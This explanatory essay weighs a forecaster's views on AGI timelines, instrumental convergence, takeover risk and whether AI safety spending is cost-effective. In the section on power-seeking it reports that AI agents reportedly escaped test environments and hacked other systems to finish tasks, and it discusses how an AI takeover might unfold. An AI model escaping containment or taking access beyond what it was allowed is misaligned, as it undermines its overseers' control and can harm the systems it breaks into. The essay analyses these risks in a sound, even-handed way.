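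If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of 1,000 hours, roughly six months of full-time work, after a little over five more doublings. That would take about nineteen months, until mid-2028. Trends like this can break, and a model that completes half of such tasks is far from being a reliable employee. Still, Mathers's guess that fewer than twenty jumps remained looks better supported than he thought, and his strong confidence that AGI is more than ten years away looks less justified.

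Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January prediction about time horizons that already looked clearly too conservative by early March. At the start of the year, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid development. The review gave one author's median date for fully automated coding as 2029 and another's as the early 2030s.

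By November the group had sharply shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasters have long expected AGI early, and their main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. But they had recently been lengthening their timelines, so the change is harder to dismiss as habit.

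Mathers does not seem to have said publicly whether any of this has changed his mind. It probably should have, at least somewhat. His earlier view is easier to defend if "real AGI" has to include manual work, as his 2025 comments suggested, because METR's software tasks are poor evidence about robots.

### Could slow institutions delay the danger?

One of Mathers's older doubts is about what happens after the technology works. In *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical* (2023), he linked to an essay by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang on why AI might not transform the economy soon. He called it "pretty shallow" but thought most of its lines of argument were worth thinking through.

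Ramani and Wang's main argument is about bottlenecks. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, in which AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction. Because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings, the economy might only double in size. If half of all labour goes into each product and people want the two in fixed proportions, the labour needed for the old output falls from 1 to 0.5/100 + 0.5, or 0.505, so the same workforce can produce almost twice as much. Even if AI becomes much better at writing, output cannot much more than double until construction improves.

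They applied the same reasoning to research, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work, and to knowledge that experts have never written down. They also warned that the methods of 2023 might soon reach their limits. That warning now looks wrong, but the argument about bottlenecks has held up better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

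Slow adoption would give governments and researchers more time, and AI systems that still needed people to run factories would have a reason to keep people alive. But an argument about economic growth only partly applies to the risk of takeover. Hospitals and building firms can take decades to reorganise around a new tool, while an AI system that breaks into computer networks doesn't have to wait for them. If Soares is right about how a takeover would happen, bottlenecks in construction offer little protection.

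### Would powerful AI systems seek power?

Arguments for takeover usually rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that gaining power and resources is useful for almost any goal. In a forum comment, Mathers said he had always understood this as a claim about what helps an agent achieve its goals. He knew that people also said real AI systems would pursue power "fanatically", but thought they meant this as a likely consequence of instrumental convergence, not as part of the idea itself. He was relying on his memory of reading Bostrom more than ten years earlier, and said he could be wrong.

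Mathers remembered correctly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition, which is about whether attaining something would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals, not about what any particular agent will do.

Money helps with nearly everything people want, yet few people rob banks. They might get caught, they have easier ways to pay the rent, and most think robbery is wrong. An AI system could similarly refrain from seizing power if its developers manage to give it values that rule that out, or if the attempt looks likely to fail.

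An AI might also never consider seeking power. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of squirrels, which hide nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it. He wondered whether an AI could design advanced technology in the same narrow way, with no general tendency to plan. Soares agreed that this would be the best way to save the world if it were possible, but did not expect it to be. He thought any system able to design something that works in the real world must already be focusing on how to bring about particular results.

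*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that there is an element of truth in calling power a convergent goal, but that the idea may be of limited use for predicting behaviour. This is partly because it isn't always clear which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune would be more useful than a seat in parliament for some goals and less useful for others.

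Mathers therefore identifies a real gap, but he has not said how likely he thinks AI systems are to cross it. Someone could accept his distinction and still put the probability of misalignment at 95%, as Soares does, by arguing that training will in practice produce systems with ambitious goals and few scruples.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If the agents did this to finish their assigned tasks, they were using extra access as a means to an end, much as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. A takeover would also require systems to keep such access after the task was over, while people were trying to take it away. An escape from a test is much weaker evidence that they would do that.

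## Why does he still think the risk deserves money and attention?

Mathers thinks people should pay to prevent an outcome as bad as extinction even if it is very unlikely. In March 2024, in the discussion about worried and sceptical forecasters, he wrote that it was probably worth spending a small share of the world's output to reduce a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an outcome, and that spending on AI safety so far was tiny by comparison. He added that the case for funding would in some ways look better if superforecasters were clearly well calibrated about AI, because everyone could then rely on their low estimate of around 1 in 1,000, which he considers high enough to justify funding.

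An illustrative calculation shows how much a risk of that size matters. If there are eight billion people and a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills them all, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

Very probably nobody will die, but the expected death toll is eight million, which makes the risk as serious as a disaster certain to kill that many people.

Mathers cited Greaves and MacAskill (2021), *The case for strong longtermism*, in support, and they use the same figure. They argue that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%, and say that even a highly conservative estimate for the coming century should be at least 0.1%. They also guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes,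 which would lower a 0.1% risk to 0.099%. If humanity can otherwise expect 10^14 more lives, that reduction works out at 100 lives saved for every $100, compared with about 0.025 for malaria nets.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Critics often compare arguments for acting on small risks of catastrophe to Pascal's mugging, in which someone talks you into a large sacrifice with a tiny, unsupported chance of a huge payoff. Mathers thinks that label is a big mistake if the 1 in 1,000 estimate is relatively robust. People routinely guard against unlikely dangers. In a comment on Bouchard's essay about the AI bubble, Chappell said that a general rule of ignoring credible risks because they are improbable would be disastrous in aviation, nuclear safety and insurance.

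The "if" matters because Mathers had said in the same comment that the case for trusting the superforecasters' figure was not all that strong. A single donor's chance of averting a catastrophe is also much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting one, so $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance, which is closer to a Pascal's mugging. Still, one taxpayer's share of a flood barrier is also very unlikely to make the difference, and few people would call that a reason not to build it. The worry is more serious for a donor counting on an astronomical payoff than for a government setting a whole budget.

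### Society's money and effective altruists' money

In January 2026 Mathers told fergusq that he didn't know how much EA money, if any, should go to AI safety. People in EA look for the single best use of their money, which is very hard to identify, and many worthwhile projects will fall short of it. He was more confident that society as a whole should spend something on the risk of AGI arriving in the next ten years. He gives to animal welfare himself, and says he does AI-related work, such as forecasting, because people will pay more for it.

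These positions are consistent, as the illustrative numbers show. The table below counts only the eight billion people in the example and keeps Greaves and MacAskill's guess that spending $1 billion removes 1% of the risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected deaths averted by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 16 million | about $60 |

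The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, uses a value of life that implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, or $10 million for each life saved. By that standard, $12,500 per life is well worth paying, even if the guess about what $1 billion can do is a hundred times too optimistic. But malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so a donor who accepts the 0.1% figure and counts only people alive now should buy nets, though they could still vote for a government that funds AI safety.

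Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if we place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent AI disasters, nuclear war and pandemics. They think governments should rely on this argument because following the longtermist one would mean imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk.

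Neither result applies directly to a risk of 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley start from a 10% existential risk from AI over a century. Jones's simulations use risks between 0 and 2%, and in his central case the best amount to spend falls to zero if either the risk or the effectiveness of spending is about a fifth as large. So at 0.1%, Mathers's claim depends on some cheap measures being effective.

The case for spending on the risk also depends on how much other people already spend. A commenter, AïdaLahlou, doubted that AI could still count as a neglected problem when so much public and private money was going into it. Mathers replied that most people in the field are just trying to make AI more capable and reliable. He said work on reliability might also reduce the existential risk, but he didn't think this was obvious.

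### How much future does preventing one catastrophe buy?

Counting future generations could make AI safety far better value than malaria nets, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the usual way of counting them. He points out that preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't prevent a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a disaster caused by technology invented centuries from now. If later risks stay high, humanity probably won't last long anyway. In May 2025, Mathers asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading longtermist or EA organisation had answered Thorstad.

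Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* contains a simple model of this. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to complete (1 − r)/r more centuries. At a constant 10%, that is

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9

or about ten centuries, counting the one in which the catastrophe happens. Greaves and MacAskill's 10^14 lives correspond to 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each. Replacing 10,000 centuries with ten cuts the benefit of their AI spending from 100 lives per $100 to 0.1. That is still four times what malaria nets achieve, but a fourfold advantage means little when it rests on a guess about what $1 billion can do.

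Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, similarly corrects a published estimate that protection against pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total existential risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

The higher the risk in every century, the less future there is to save. People who think the risk is high now can avoid this conclusion if they also believe in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which the risk drops to almost nothing. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of life at the present level. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

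Mathers partly answered this in a forum comment. He put at least a 25% chance on existential risk falling below 1 in 100,000 per century after a few generations of expansion to other stars, once there were about 60 colonies with plans to expand further. He argued that most risks other than AI threaten a civilisation on a single planet, and that the speed of light makes it hard for any danger to reach everywhere at once. He also warned that people might not bother to settle the stars if nobody on Earth would gain much from it.

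At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about 100,000 centuries. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity survives long enough to settle many stars and chooses to do so. Mathers's 25% then adds 0.10 × 0.25 × 100,000, or 2,500 centuries, to the expected future. Even if both guesses are ten times too high, the gain is 25 centuries, which is more than the original ten centuries. To defeat the reply, Thorstad would need to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely. He declines to give a figure, saying that readers would rightly object that he hadn't supported it.

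The reply is weakest on AI. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Toby Ord's view that a few risks, including unaligned AGI, would probably hit every planet if they hit one, though the essay questions whether this is true of AI. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that spreading out could increase the danger, because each independent settlement is another place where someone might release self-replicating machines or something else able to destroy a galactic civilisation. Mathers's reply therefore works best if people have dealt with dangerous AI before they leave Earth.

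Thorstad also doubts that future populations will be as large as longtermists assume, since birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer. Greenblatt answered that low fertility is unlikely to last, because natural selection favours people who have more children. He also replied that many people hope to create vast numbers of digital minds.

Thorstad replies that longtermists' estimates are so large that their case could hold up against any one of his objections, but might not hold up against all of them together. Mathers has some sympathy with this. He thinks that if people keep finding ways in which the estimates could be wildly wrong, they should at some point stop trusting them, and he finds it disturbing that leading organisations seem to have ignored Thorstad's work. But he also thinks Thorstad takes his points a bit too far, and has probably looked less hard for mistakes that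 make the future seem too small than for ones that make it seem too big.

Mathers's doubts give him a reason to be unsure whether effective altruists should spend their money on AI safety, because at a 0.1% risk it is a better use of money than malaria nets only if future lives are counted. His doubts weaken the case for spending by society as a whole much less, since the eight million expected deaths can support that case.

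### Could the spending be useless or harmful?

Bouchard thinks even that figure is much too high, and gives AGI itself less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in the next decade. Bouchard asked what share of the world's resources should go to defence against aliens, given that a Harvard astrophysicist had warned that alien probes may already be in the solar system. In January Mathers answered a similar worry by pointing to the companies and scientists who take AGI seriously, and agreed that more scepticism is reasonable about a technology nobody serious is working on.

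Bouchard also objects that nobody yet knows enough about how AGI will work to prepare for it, and that the same money will achieve far more once they do. This objection would apply even if the probability were higher. Another commenter, Mjreard, replied that most of the work consists of things like testing existing models for dangerous abilities and studying how they work internally. That is a good answer if AGI develops from today's systems, but much of the effort could be wasted if AGI needs science that nobody has discovered.

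Safety work could also do harm. The commenter Arepo worried that it takes money from causes such as nuclear disarmament, and that some proposals made in its name, including an arms race with China and airstrikes on data centres, increase existential risk. Mjreard thought very little EA money went to people with such ideas. David T argued that even a pause passed by an elected legislature could be a mistake if the AI it stopped would have been harmless and useful to medical research. In the interview *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying about existential risk had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, which made it harder to deal with deepfake pornography and fraud.

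A risk of only 0.1% would be a weak reason not to pay researchers to test models, but a strong reason to avoid drastic measures. A policy that removed that risk entirely but raised the chance of extinction through war by 0.1 percentage points would leave the total risk about the same. If the risk from AI were 20%, the same side effect would cancel only 0.5% of the benefit.

### What would a 20% risk justify?

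The median worried participant in the 2023 study put the risk at 20%, which means 1.6 billion expected deaths in the example above. At about $60 a life, AI safety saves lives far more cheaply than malaria nets, even without counting future generations, so people with high estimates can ignore Thorstad's argument when deciding where to give. They also have reason to consider halting development and to accept the slower growth and later medical discoveries that would result.

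In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-off chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth. In his model, people who still value extra consumption when they are already rich would accept a 33% risk, while people for whom it loses value faster would accept at most 2%. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the second group would accept about 25%, because each person in the model cares only about their total chance of dying.

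If the risk were 0.1%, everyone in these examples would go ahead. At 20%, some would stop, and the decision would depend on how much AI would improve medicine. Anyone who also cares whether humanity continues has a further reason to stop, because extinction, unlike cancer, would leave no one alive.

Chappell has asked how much it matters if some supporters of AI safety expect AGI too soon. He compared them to people who overestimate the dangers of climate change, an error that does little harm if it only leads them to pollute less. The comparison fits someone who overestimates the risk from AI and gives too much to safety research, but not someone who supports a worldwide halt because they believe the risk is 20%, if it is actually 0.1% and the halt delays treatments that would have saved millions of people.
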